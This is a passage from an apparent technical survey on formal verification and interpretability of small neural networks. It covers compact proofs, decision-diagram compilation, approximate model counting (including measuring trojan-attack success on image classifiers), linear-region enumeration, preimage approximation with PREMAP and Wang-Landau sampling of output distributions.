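The shorter proofs avoid even these combinations by using the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. They use the worst case for whatever they leave unexplained, which can make the result far too pessimistic. For instance, if two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, a crude proof may use a different value for it in each part, although no real input could have both. One trick for reducing this error raised the proven accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

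The last column of the table counts the numbers still needed to describe the network fully, given what the proof assumes about its structure. For brute force, that means 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The network itself has only 8,320 weights, so its complete table is about 129,000 times as long as the network. A full table isn't yet an explanation because it contains every answer but no rule that would shorten the list, and it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed a weight or added a fifth number. The circular method of Nanda and colleagues fits in a few lines and implies which frequencies the network depends on.

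The table is still better for some purposes, such as finding every input on which a network fails. There are about 13,000 of these on average, while the cubic proof leaves up to 787,000 inputs unsettled. But if each input had ten numbers instead of four, the table would require running about 10^18 inputs, while the computation for the cubic proof would grow only about sixfold.

How short a proof can be depends on how closely the explanation fits the network. Among the sub-cubic proofs that simplified the attention pattern, the proven accuracy tended to be higher for networks where the simplification was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations for both accuracy and simplicity. The main obstacle is small errors with no known pattern. The attention pattern is a product of several grids of weights, and simplifying the whole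 product causes little error. When Gross and colleagues simplified each grid separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

### Proofs for modular addition, and networks that remain unexplained

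Researchers have since worked on similar proofs for modular addition, where the networks do have a ReLU layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes each ReLU unit by a frequency, an angle and a width, and treats the whole layer as a numerical estimate of an integral. A proof based on this description could be faster than checking every unit against every number, but it would also need to bound how far the trained weights differ from the description.

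Two papers from 2026 avoid the problem by proving results about idealised weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a network whose weights are exact cosine waves with random starting angles. For any odd prime modulus, the probability that it adds a given pair correctly approaches 1 as the number of ReLU units grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that accuracy becomes perfect in the same limit, for both cosine and square waves. These proofs don't require running any inputs, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular trained network.

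Even very small trained networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They acknowledge earlier work on modular addition, but they set a stricter standard for full understanding and don't think the field is close to meeting it for these networks. They argue that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones.

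Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers similar challenges to the public. In one, a small network reads ten symbols, drawn from a set of ten, and predicts how many of them are distinct. It has 10 billion possible inputs, and the correct answer to each is easy to compute. The puzzle is to find out how the network counts the distinct symbols.

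## How can inputs be counted without running them?

There are 2^256 possible black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, far too many to run. But for some networks, a program can work out from the weights alone how many inputs give each output. The usual method requires binary inputs and step units, so that the network computes a Boolean function, which can be written using only AND, OR and NOT. Rewriting such a function in a form that makes counting fast is called *compilation*.

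### A decision diagram for one neuron

The neuron from Shi and colleagues described earlier has three inputs and fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. A *decision diagram* for it is a flow chart for checking one input at a time, always in the same order, until the output is certain. With the order A, B, C, the diagram needs four decision points.

| Question | If the input is 1 | If the input is 0 | Firing inputs from here on |
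|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Ask B, first version | Ask B, second version | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| B, first version (A is 1) | Fires, whatever C is | Ask C | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| B, second version (A is 0) | Ask C | Doesn't fire | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| C | Doesn't fire | Fires | 0 + 1 = 1 |

A full tree would need seven questions. The diagram is smaller because two paths lead to the same question about C. If only one of A and B is 1, the neuron fires when C is 0 and not when C is 1, regardless of which of the two is 1.

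The counts in the last column are filled in from the bottom up. Only one answer to the question about C makes the neuron fire, so that question counts one input. When A and B are both 1, the neuron fires whether C is 0 or 1, which counts as two inputs. The total at the top is four, for the inputs 100, 010, 110 and 111. The work grows with the number of questions in the diagram rather than the number of inputs.

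### When to multiply and when to add

The same neuron can be written as a formula: either C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or all three are 1. Darwiche (2022), in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, explains what makes it easy to count the inputs that satisfy such a formula.

Parts joined by AND must not share any inputs, so that every solution of one part can be combined with every solution of the other and their counts multiply. In the first half of the formula, C has one permitted value and the pair A, B has three, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 solutions. If the parts share an input, the product can be wrong. For example, "A or B" and "A or C" each have three solutions, but only five combinations of values for A, B and C satisfy both, not nine.

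Alternatives joined by OR must exclude each other, so that no combination of input values is counted twice. The two halves of the formula require different values of C, so the total is 3 + 1 = 4. If alternatives overlap, the sum is too high. In "A or B", for example, A is 1 in two of the four possible pairs and B is 1 in two, which adds up to four, but only three pairs satisfy the formula. The alternatives must also cover the same input variables. If one of them leaves a variable out, its count must be doubled, because that variable can be 0 or 1.

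A circuit that meets these conditions supports other calculations that are just as fast. In an example with four inputs, Darwiche counts 9 solutions among the 16 input combinations, then fixes two of the inputs and finds that 2 of the 9 remain. Replacing the 1s at the bottom of the circuit with probabilities gives the probability of an output when some input values are more common than others, provided the inputs are independent.

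### Counting over 2^256 images

Connecting the circuits of all the neurons gives a circuit for the whole network, but neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so the simple rules no longer apply. Shi and colleagues therefore compiled the combined circuit again, gate by gate, into a *sentential decision diagram*, a more general kind of decision diagram that can be exponentially smaller.

Shi and colleagues trained small image networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, using images from the USPS dataset reduced to 16 × 16 black and white pixels. A network for 0 and 1 classified 98.74 per cent of test images correctly, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes. For one image of a 0, the diagram showed that three white pixels were enough to force the answer 0, whatever the other 253 pixels were. This covers 2^253 images, an eighth of the input space. When Shi and colleagues filled in the other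 pixels to make the image look like a 1, the network still answered 0.

They then trained two networks of the same design to tell 1 from 2, starting from different random weights. They defined an image's robustness as the smallest number of pixel flips that changes the network's answer. To find the average robustness over all images, the method starts with every image that gets a certain answer and keeps only those that would still get that answer after any single flip. It repeats this until no images are left, and counts how many drop out at each stage. In the three-input neuron, only 110 still fires after any single flip, so it takes two flips to stop it firing, while the other three firing inputs take one.

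| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips needed, all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

The accuracies are close, but over the whole input space the first network needs more than three times as many flips. But almost all images in that space are static. On real digits the ratio falls to 1.7, which is probably the better guide to how well the networks would classify smudged handwriting.

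### Pixels the network ignores

A diagram also proves which pixels have no effect on the output for any of the 2^256 possible images. Flipping a pixel in many test images can only suggest that it has no effect.

In the network for 0 and 1, many ignored pixels lay along the right and bottom edges. The first layer processes patches of 3 × 3 pixels, moving two pixels at a time, and the second layer combines the results in 2 × 2 patches, also moving two at a time. As a result, the last three rows and columns never affect the output. They contain 87 pixels, so every image produces the same output as at least 2^87 − 1 others.

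That follows from the design. But Shi and colleagues also found a block of pixels nearer the middle that the network ignored because of its trained weights. These pixels fed only one filter in the second layer, and the network's answer did not depend on that filter.

### When the diagram becomes too large

Compilation only helps if the diagram stays small. For a neuron with n inputs and arbitrary weights, the known upper limit on the diagram's size grows like 2^(n/2), or about 10^38 nodes for 256 inputs. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) notes that some neurons need exponentially large *ordered* diagrams, which test inputs in a fixed order, so an efficient compiler has to approximate.

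One approximation is to round the weights to whole numbers. Partway through the questions, the earlier answers matter only through how much the remaining inputs must still contribute. With whole-number weights, many paths reach the same remaining amount and can merge. The diagram then needs at most roughly n × W nodes, where W is the sum of the sizes of the weights and the threshold. With 256 inputs and no weight or threshold above 100, that is about 6.6 million nodes. Each extra digit of precision multiplies W, and therefore the limit, by about ten.

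Shi and colleagues tested rounding on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell 0 from 1. One digit of precision gave about 97.8 per cent accuracy and two digits gave 98.6 per cent. At five digits, all ten compilations ran out of memory, though there was little reason to use that much precision. A count made after rounding describes the rounded neuron and may be wrong for the original. The image networks didn't need rounding because each unit in their first layer reads only nine pixels.

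*Binarized* networks go further and restrict the weights to +1 and −1. A unit then fires when at least k of its n inputs match the signs of their weights. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) build a diagram for such a unit with about k × (n − k) nodes, or 2,500 for a unit that needs 50 of 100 inputs. Their results for complete input spaces show that combining the units is still difficult.

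| Inputs | Units in hidden layers | Possible inputs | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 512 | 288 | Almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 65,536 | 18,864 | 0.78 s |
| 36 | 15 and 10 | 69 billion | 153 million | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 1.8 × 10^19 | None completed | Over 8 hours |

The 36-input network recognised only 27 per cent of digits, and it was still small enough for a computer to run all 69 billion of its inputs. The 256-pixel networks of Shi and colleagues compiled more easily, probably because their units take input from small patches, while every unit here takes input from the whole previous layer. Shi's networks also had only two possible answers instead of ten.

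Diagrams can handle much larger networks when they cover only the images close to a given one. For a network with 784 inputs, Zhang and colleagues counted the answers for all images within six pixel flips of a digit, about 3 × 10^14 images, in four minutes on average. A longer version, *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), speeds up diagram construction by using several processor cores, but reports the same maximum size of 784 inputs and 200 hidden units.

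De Colnet, Szeider and Zhang (2025), in *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF*, prove that a system of conditions can be compiled efficiently if the conditions overlap in a nearly tree-like way and each has only a few possible states once some inputs are known. The condition "an even number of these inputs are 1" has two such states. For a binarized unit, the state is the number of known inputs that have their preferred value, so the number of possible states grows with the unit's threshold. The units in a fully connected layer also overlap completely, because they share all their inputs.

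### Estimating the count

Since exact counting is hard in general, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, settle for an estimate with a guaranteed margin of error. Their tool, NPAQ, translates a binarized network and a property into one logical formula. It then estimates how many inputs satisfy the formula:

1. Add a random condition that about half of all inputs meet, such as "an even number of these bits are 1".
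2. Keep adding such conditions until only a few solutions remain.
3. List the remaining solutions with a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a formula true.
4. If s solutions remain after m conditions, estimate the total as s × 2^m.

For the three-input neuron, the condition "A and B are equal" leaves two of the four firing inputs, 110 and 111, and doubling that gives an estimate of 4. The condition "B is 1" leaves three, which gives an estimate of 6. The program repeats the process with new conditions to make a bad estimate unlikely. With the settings Baluta and colleagues used, the final estimate has at least an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

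Random sampling is simpler but works badly for rare events. If a property fails on one input in a billion, a million random samples will probably include no failures. The halving method gives the same relative accuracy for rare and common events.

Baluta and colleagues attempted 1,056 counts on 84 networks with up to 51,410 parameters, and 97.1 per cent of the counts finished within 24 hours each. Some counts measured the success of *trojan attacks*, in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. Fixing the pattern left 2^96 possible images. In one network, the attack worked on 72.9 per cent of test images but on only about 14 per cent of all images with the pattern. Even allowing for the error margin, the second figure would be below 25 per cent, so the test set did not represent the whole space well.

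Narrowing the guaranteed margin of error makes counting take longer. Three counts tested whether a person's sex, race or marital status changed a predicted income. Reducing the permitted error from 80 to 10 per cent made these counts take 11 to 26 times as long, but changed the estimates by less than 10 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues compared NPAQ with their exact diagrams on 115 counts. NPAQ's estimate was within its stated margin of the exact count in 89 cases (77 per cent), slightly below the promised 80 per cent, but chance could easily account for the difference. The exact method was also faster, by an average of 5 to 1,340 times depending on the group of tests, all of which involved at most four pixel flips.

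### What newer counters can handle

Translating a binarized network with a few hundred units into ordinary logical clauses can produce millions of clauses. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a counter that handles the units directly. They compared it with other counters on 960 robustness problems from Baluta and colleagues, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem.

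| Counter | Type | Problems finished |
|---|---|---|
| PBCount | Exact | 0 |
| Ganak | Exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC | Approximate | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | Approximate | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN, the new counter | Approximate | 868 |

The new counter can also write a certificate that a separate program checks. This slows it down, but 827 problems still passed the whole process, compared with 41 for the earlier certified method. The certificate confirms that the counter followed its procedure, though an unlucky set of random conditions can still give a poor estimate. While developing the checks, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing was unlikely to catch.

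These results are stronger evidence that approximate counting is fast than that it can handle sets too large to run. The largest regions in the robustness problems contain only about 75 million images, which one processor core could run in about a minute at the speeds Jia and Rinard measured for the aircraft networks. The trojan problems are a better example of what approximate counting adds, because their 2^96 images are too many to run. Yang and colleagues left the diagrams of Zhang and colleagues out of their comparison, so it doesn't settle whether exact or approximate methods are now ahead.

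Counters for other kinds of formula are improving too. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (2026) reports a method at least a thousand times faster than earlier ones. It works on formulas that are true if any one of a list of alternatives holds. NPAQ produces a long list of clauses that must all hold, so the speedup doesn't carry over directly.

### More than one bit per value

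Many networks on small devices store each value in several bits. *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, by Downing, Eiers and colleagues, splits the calculation for these networks into cases. Each ReLU unit can output zero, the largest value its format allows, or something in between. Their tool, VerQ2, follows every combination of cases that some input can produce and counts the inputs for each. Each input fits only one combination, so the counts add up to the total.

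They used it on two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. For one patient with the disease, they let two measurements each take any of 33 values, giving 1,089 inputs. The first network misclassified 12 of them and the second 273. But across 11 such regions, the second network classified an average of 95.4 per cent of inputs correctly and the first 90.4 per cent, so a network that does better around one patient can do worse overall.

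## How can a continuous input space be divided up and counted?

Compilation handles inputs that are 0 or 1, but many networks take continuous inputs, such as distances and angles. These inputs can't all be listed, because there is always another value between any two. Researchers therefore divide the input space into pieces and measure the volume of each one. With one input, volume means length, and with two it means area.

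### Linear regions

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has one input and two units. The first unit switches on when x rises above 0 and the second when x rises above 1.

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Off | Off | 0 | Always 0 |
| 0 to 1 | On | Off | x | Same as the input |
| Above 1 | On | On | x − (x − 1) | Always 1 |

Each row is a *linear region*, a part of the input space on which the network acts as one linear formula plus a constant. In two of the three regions, infinitely many inputs share one output. Each output strictly between 0 and 1 comes from exactly one input, and no input gives an output below 0 or above 1. Two units have four possible on-off patterns, but the one with only the second unit on never occurs, because any x above 1 is also above 0.

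With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches between off and on at a straight line. The first line divides the plane into two regions. Every later line crosses each earlier one at most once, and these crossings cut the new line into segments, each of which splits one region in two. The second line therefore adds at most two regions, the third at most three, and so on. Ten lines give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. Ten units have 1,024 on-off patterns, so at least 968 never occur.

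For one hidden layer with n units and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is the sum of "n choose j" for j from 0 to d, where "n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j units out of n. With n = 10 and d = 2, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2^n, and every on-off pattern of the units can occur.

### Listing every region

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, avoid checking every on-off pattern by adding one unit at a time:

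1. Start with the whole input space as a single region.
2. Check whether the next unit's switching boundary passes through the region. This takes a linear program, a standard calculation that can find a point satisfying a list of linear conditions or show that there is none.
3. If the boundary misses the region, leave the region whole. If it passes through, split the region and continue on each side separately.
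4. When no units are left in the layer, record the region.
5. For a deeper network, repeat the process inside each region with the next layer.

In the one-input example, the boundary at 0 splits the line in two. The boundary at 1 misses the left part and splits the right part, which gives three regions. The fifth step works because the first layer is linear inside each of its regions, so the second layer's boundaries are flat there. They can bend where they cross from one first-layer region to another.

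Before this, researchers mostly estimated the number of regions by running random inputs through the network and recording the on-off patterns. Balestriero and LeCun gave both methods the same computing time on single-layer networks with random weights. These are the results for networks with 128 units.

| Inputs | Regions | Found by random sampling | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127 | 127 | 100% |
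| 4 | 4,271 | 3,288 | 77% |
| 8 | 386,566 | 136,748 | 35% |

Sampling misses small regions, and regions tend to fill a smaller share of the space as inputs are added. A cube whose sides are a tenth of each input's range fills a hundredth of the space with two inputs and a hundred-millionth with eight. The missed regions may therefore have little total volume, so a sample could still estimate average behaviour well, but it would be a poor way to find the smallest region.

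The theoretical maximum for eight inputs and 128 units is about 1.5 trillion regions, roughly four million times the number in the table. Balestriero and LeCun call the known limits of this kind loose and uninformative.

In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, Drammis, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked with trained networks that sort images of handwritten characters into 15 classes. The images range from 14 × 14 to 28 × 28 pixels, and the networks have two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 units each. Because there are far more pixels than units, nearly all the first layer's on-off patterns can occur, up to 32,768 for 15 units.

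The researchers made each first-layer pattern a separate task and divided the tasks among 99 processors. In one network with 441 input pixels and 15 units per layer, a task took 43 seconds on average, and the whole job took about 390 processor-hours, or four hours with every processor busy. They counted more than a hundred million regions. Adding two units to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the time by about ten, while larger images made less difference. If that growth continued, two layers of 25 units would take the same processors about 45 years.

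Some tasks took much longer than others, and Drammis and colleagues traced this to the number of first-layer units that were on. If all of these units are off in a region, the second layer receives the same values throughout, so none of its boundaries can cross the region. With more units on, the second layer's input can vary in more ways, and the layer creates more regions.

### Counting violations by splitting

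A list of regions doesn't directly show how often a network breaks a safety property. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count violations with the help of an ordinary verifier. They point out that turning a network into a binarized one generally changes which inputs violate a property, so a count for the binarized version doesn't apply to the original. Their exact method works on boxes, which allow each input a range of values:

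1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains a violation. If not, its violation rate is 0 per cent.
2. Ask whether the box contains a safe input. If not, its violation rate is 100 per cent.
3. If the box contains both, cut it in half and repeat the process on each half.
4. Add up the sizes of the boxes where every input is a violation, and divide by the size of the original box.

Suppose the one-input network above must output at least 0.25 for inputs from 0 to 2. The full range contains both violations and safe inputs, so the method cuts it at 1. All inputs from 1 to 2 are safe, but the other half needs two more cuts, at 0.5 and 0.25, which leave the inputs below 0.25 as the only violations. The violation rate is 0.25 ÷ 2, or 12.5 per cent. If the required output were 0.3, halving would never land on the boundary, so the method would keep cutting until the boxes were as small as the computer's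 precision allowed.

In Marzari and colleagues' example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and any negative output is a violation. Rounding each input to two decimal places gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs. The method finds 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7 per cent. A computer could run the network on every point in such a small grid, but the splitting method can classify a whole box at once, however many grid points it contains.

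### A lower limit from random halving

The exact method calls the verifier so often that it soon becomes too slow. Marzari and colleagues therefore developed CountingProVe, which follows one random path through the boxes:

1. Sample some violations in the box, and cut the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the box is simple enough for an exact count to finish in a fraction of a second.
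4. Multiply the number of violations left by 2 for each cut made, then reduce the result slightly as a safety margin.
5. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the smallest result.

Suppose one cut divides the 8,951 violations into 5,000 and 3,951. Doubling the count on the side that is kept gives either 10,000 or 7,902, which average 8,951. The average equals the true count wherever the cut falls, because each violation has a 50 per cent chance of being on the kept side. A badly placed cut makes the results vary more, so the smallest result may be far too low, but it doesn't make the guarantee less reliable.

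The guarantee comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity exceeds a given multiple of its average. Dividing each result by a safety margin of 2^β keeps the probability that a single run exceeds the true count below 2^−β. The smallest of t results is too high only if all t are, which has a probability below 2^−βt. Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the chance of error is below 2^−7, or about 0.8 per cent. They obtain an upper limit by counting safe inputs in the same way and subtracting their share from 100 per cent.

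| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Time | CountingProVe range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13–57.5% | 34 min |
| Small test network | 5 | None | Over 24 h | 8.42–13.2% | 122 min |
| Small test network | 10 | None | Over 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| One ACAS Xu network | 5 | None | Over 24 h | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

The property in the ACAS Xu row limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate it, and they can be ranked by their violation rates.

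For rates as high as these, however, plain random sampling would give a narrower range much faster. If the true rate is 3 per cent, 100,000 random inputs give a 99 per cent confidence range of about 0.14 percentage points either way, and a computer can run them in under a second. The exact splitting method has the advantage of showing where the violations are. Marzari and colleagues suggest using this information to block unsafe actions or add training data where the network fails.

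### Bounding a preimage from inside and outside

The boxes of violations form the preimage of the forbidden outputs. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates preimages without running a verifier on each box. It replaces each ReLU unit with straight lines above and below it, then combines these into linear bounds on the network's output.

The one-input network shows how this works when the goal is to find which inputs from 0 to 2 give an output of at least 0.25. The first unit is on throughout, so its output is x. The second switches on partway, but its output stays between 0 and x/2. The network's output is therefore at least x − x/2 = x/2 and at most x. Every input from 0.5 to 2 gives at least 0.25 because x/2 is at least 0.25 there, and no input below 0.25 does because the output is at most x.

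The true preimage runs from 0.25 to 2. The *inner approximation*, from 0.5 to 2, covers 86 per cent of it, and the *outer approximation* happens to match it exactly. If PREMAP cuts the range at 1, where the second unit switches on, the network's output equals x to the left of the cut and 1 to the right, so the inner approximation becomes exact too.

With more inputs, the linear limits enclose *polytopes*, which are shapes with flat sides. The full method has five steps:

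1. Compute linear limits over the whole input region, which gives a first polytope.
2. Use random inputs to estimate the volume of the true preimage and of the polytope.
3. Pick the piece where the gap between these volumes is largest, and cut it in two.
4. Compute new limits for both halves, adjusting the slopes of the lines to make the gap as small as possible.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the polytopes cover a chosen share of the preimage, such as 90 per cent.

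A cut can divide the input space at a value of one input or along the boundary where one unit switches on. Cutting input ranges works well for a few inputs, but halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image just once would create 2^784 boxes. For images, PREMAP therefore cuts along the unit boundaries.

Every input in an inner approximation gives the required output, even if the random samples are unrepresentative. The samples guide the cuts and provide an estimate of coverage. For example, PREMAP reported 100 per cent coverage of a set of slightly altered digit images that a leading verifier had failed to settle. The samples could have missed a few uncovered images, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the network classifies every image in the set correctly.

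### From parking spaces to traffic signs

In Zhang and colleagues' simplest test, a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units assigns a car to one of four parking lots. An earlier exact method needed 13 polytopes per lot and 53 minutes on average. PREMAP covered 94.5 per cent of each preimage with about four polytopes in 1.1 seconds.

The team also tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 units, though only on images close to a given digit. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, PREMAP covered 75 per cent of the images that the network still classified correctly, using 563 polytopes, in about six minutes. An earlier version covered 16.5 per cent. The newer one uses each cut to tighten the limits throughout the network, instead of only at the unit where it cuts.

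Patches are harder, because the pixels inside them can take any value. PREMAP fully covered a 3 × 3 patch in the centre with one polytope. For a 4 × 4 patch there, it covered only 43 per cent after using 678 polytopes and running for more than eight minutes. In a corner, where pixels matter less, it covered 86 per cent for a 7 × 7 patch.

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended the method to convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping patches. Their version, PREMAP2, is better at choosing which unit to cut at and draws new samples when a piece has too few. They tested it on traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels with patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. The first layer of the convolutional network alone has 28,800 units. The table shows how often each version covered 90 per cent of the preimage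 within ten minutes.

| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50% | 85% |
| Convolutional | 36% | 70% |

Björklund and colleagues also report large gains for PREMAP2 on controllers with few inputs, but in those tests they made both versions cut at units. In a task where an aircraft has to rejoin a formation, PREMAP covered none of the preimage in ten minutes and PREMAP2 covered 46.5 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues had the original PREMAP cut input ranges instead, it covered 75 per cent in about three minutes, so for a controller like this the choice of cut matters more than the version of the tool.

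Inner and outer approximations are most useful together. Björklund and colleagues applied both to a two-input network that flags unusual data. The network certainly treats inputs inside the inner approximation as ordinary and certainly flags inputs outside the outer one, so only those in between remain undecided. The two calculations took 6.9 and 2.9 seconds.

### Accepting a small error

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method that gives up the guarantee that every input in the approximation produces the required output. RF-ProVe runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and builds many small decision trees that separate inputs with the required output from the rest. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe selects those in which every sample produces the required output.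 If a selected box has fewer than 1,379 samples, RF-ProVe draws 1,379 new inputs from it and discards the box if any of them produces a different output.

The method tests 1,379 random inputs per box because, if less than 99.5 per cent of the box were correct, the chance that all of them would be correct is below 0.995^1379, or about 0.1 per cent. This limit applies to each box separately, so when the method checks thousands of boxes, a few that are less than 99.5 per cent correct may still pass.

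The researchers compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP and the exact method. The target was 90 per cent coverage for VCAS (the simplified system for climbs and descents) and the formation task, and 75 per cent for the lunar lander (a simulated spacecraft).

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrong inputs included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | None | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | None | 12.8 s |
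| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | None | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Rejoining a formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | None | 656 s |
| Rejoining a formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Without the extra check, about 3.5 per cent of the inputs in the lander's boxes were wrong. Even 0.3 per cent may be too much if the boxes are meant to mark safe states, because the wrong inputs could come up when a controller is in use. The error hardly matters if the boxes are used to find where a network tends to fail.

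Marzari and colleagues didn't test images, which they consider less meaningful for this kind of safety analysis. Their trees make at most five cuts in a row, so a box can restrict no more than five inputs, which is unlikely to be enough for an image with hundreds of pixels.

In October 2026, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* brought approximate preimages into training. A safety certificate is a function, here a neural network, that must meet certain conditions at every state for a system to count as safe. Training usually alternates with verification, and each round corrects the failures found in the last. A standard search finds individual failures, whereas the new method approximates whole regions of them. Correcting whole regions at once reduces the number of rounds needed. In a toy example, the target was to cover 95 per cent of the unsafe area.

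### Regions and preimages compared

Linear regions group inputs by how the network computes its output, and preimages group them by the output itself. In the parking example, the true preimage of the first lot is close to a plain square, but the exact method needed ten polytopes to describe it because it had to handle each linear region separately. The difference is much larger in the networks of Drammis and colleagues, which have only 15 classes for more than a hundred million regions, so at least one class must appear in more than six million of them.

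A region can also contain inputs with different answers. In the one-input network, the boundary for outputs of at least 0.25 falls inside a region. Two networks can have identical preimages but different on-off patterns. For instance, adding two units to the one-input network, one contributing ReLU(x − 5) and the other −ReLU(x − 5), changes no output but creates a new pattern for inputs above 5.

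This makes a region map better for studying how a network's units divide up the computation, or for predicting exactly how a small change in the input changes the output. A preimage is usually shorter and takes less computation when the question is how often a controller gives a dangerous command, because it can leave out boundaries that don't affect the answer.

If PREMAP cuts at every unit that can switch, the network is exactly linear on every piece, and the inner and outer approximations match. Björklund and colleagues did this for a network with three inputs and two hidden units that predicts whether a person has a high income. When they weighted the inputs by a statistical model of the population, the network predicted a high income for 69.5 per cent of men and 58.4 per cent of women, although it had no information about sex during training. These percentages still varied by a few points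 between runs because they estimated the volumes from random samples.

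## How are outputs spread over all possible inputs?

PREMAP can estimate volumes from random samples because enough of them land in each piece. This doesn't work in the space of 28 × 28 grey-scale images. A random image there looks like static, and a digit classifier gives almost all static a similar logit, so the output distribution has one enormous peak and random sampling measures only that peak.

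Random inputs can miss most of a network's output range. Suppose a network counts the white pixels in a 16 × 16 black-and-white image. Its output can be anything from 0 to 256, but nearly all of a million random images would have between 88 and 168 white pixels, less than a third of the range. About one random image in 4 × 10^15 has 64 or fewer white pixels, and only one of the 2^256 possible images is completely white.

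### A random walk that avoids common outputs

Physicists have a similar problem when they want to know how many arrangements of a system have each energy. In 2001, Fugao Wang and David Landau introduced an algorithm that estimates these numbers with a random walk. Liu and colleagues applied it to neural networks by treating the input as the arrangement and the logit as the energy. *Wang-Landau sampling* works as follows:

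1. Divide the output values into bins and set up two histograms, both starting at zero. S is a running estimate of the logarithm of the number of inputs in each bin, and H counts the visits to each bin in the current round.
2. From the current input x, propose a slightly different input x′, such as the same image with one pixel changed.
3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, e^(S(x) − S(x′)) × q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)), and otherwise stay at x. S(x) is the entry for the bin that x falls into, and q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x.
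4. In the bin where the walk is now, add a fixed amount to S and 1 to H.
5. When H is roughly flat, halve the fixed amount, reset H to zero, keep S and start another round.

Because S is a logarithm, e^(S(x) − S(x′)) is the estimated number of inputs in the old bin divided by the estimated number in the new one. If both directions are equally likely to be proposed, the walk therefore always accepts a move to a rarer output and often rejects a move to a more common one.

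In the eight-input network from the first section, the three outputs have preimages of 1, 3 and 4 inputs. Suppose S already has the right values and each step flips a random bit. The walk always accepts a move from 100 to 000, because 3 ÷ 1 is more than 1, but accepts the reverse move only one time in three. In the long run it spends a third of its time on each output, while uniform sampling would spend an eighth, three-eighths and a half. If S is too low for some output, the walk visits that output too often, and each visit raises S until the visits even out. The finished histogram gives the ratio 1:3:4, and scaling it to the known total of eight inputs gives the counts.

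*Density of States in Neural Networks* applies the same algorithm to a network's weights rather than its inputs, to estimate how many weight settings give each value of the loss.

### Choosing which pixel to change

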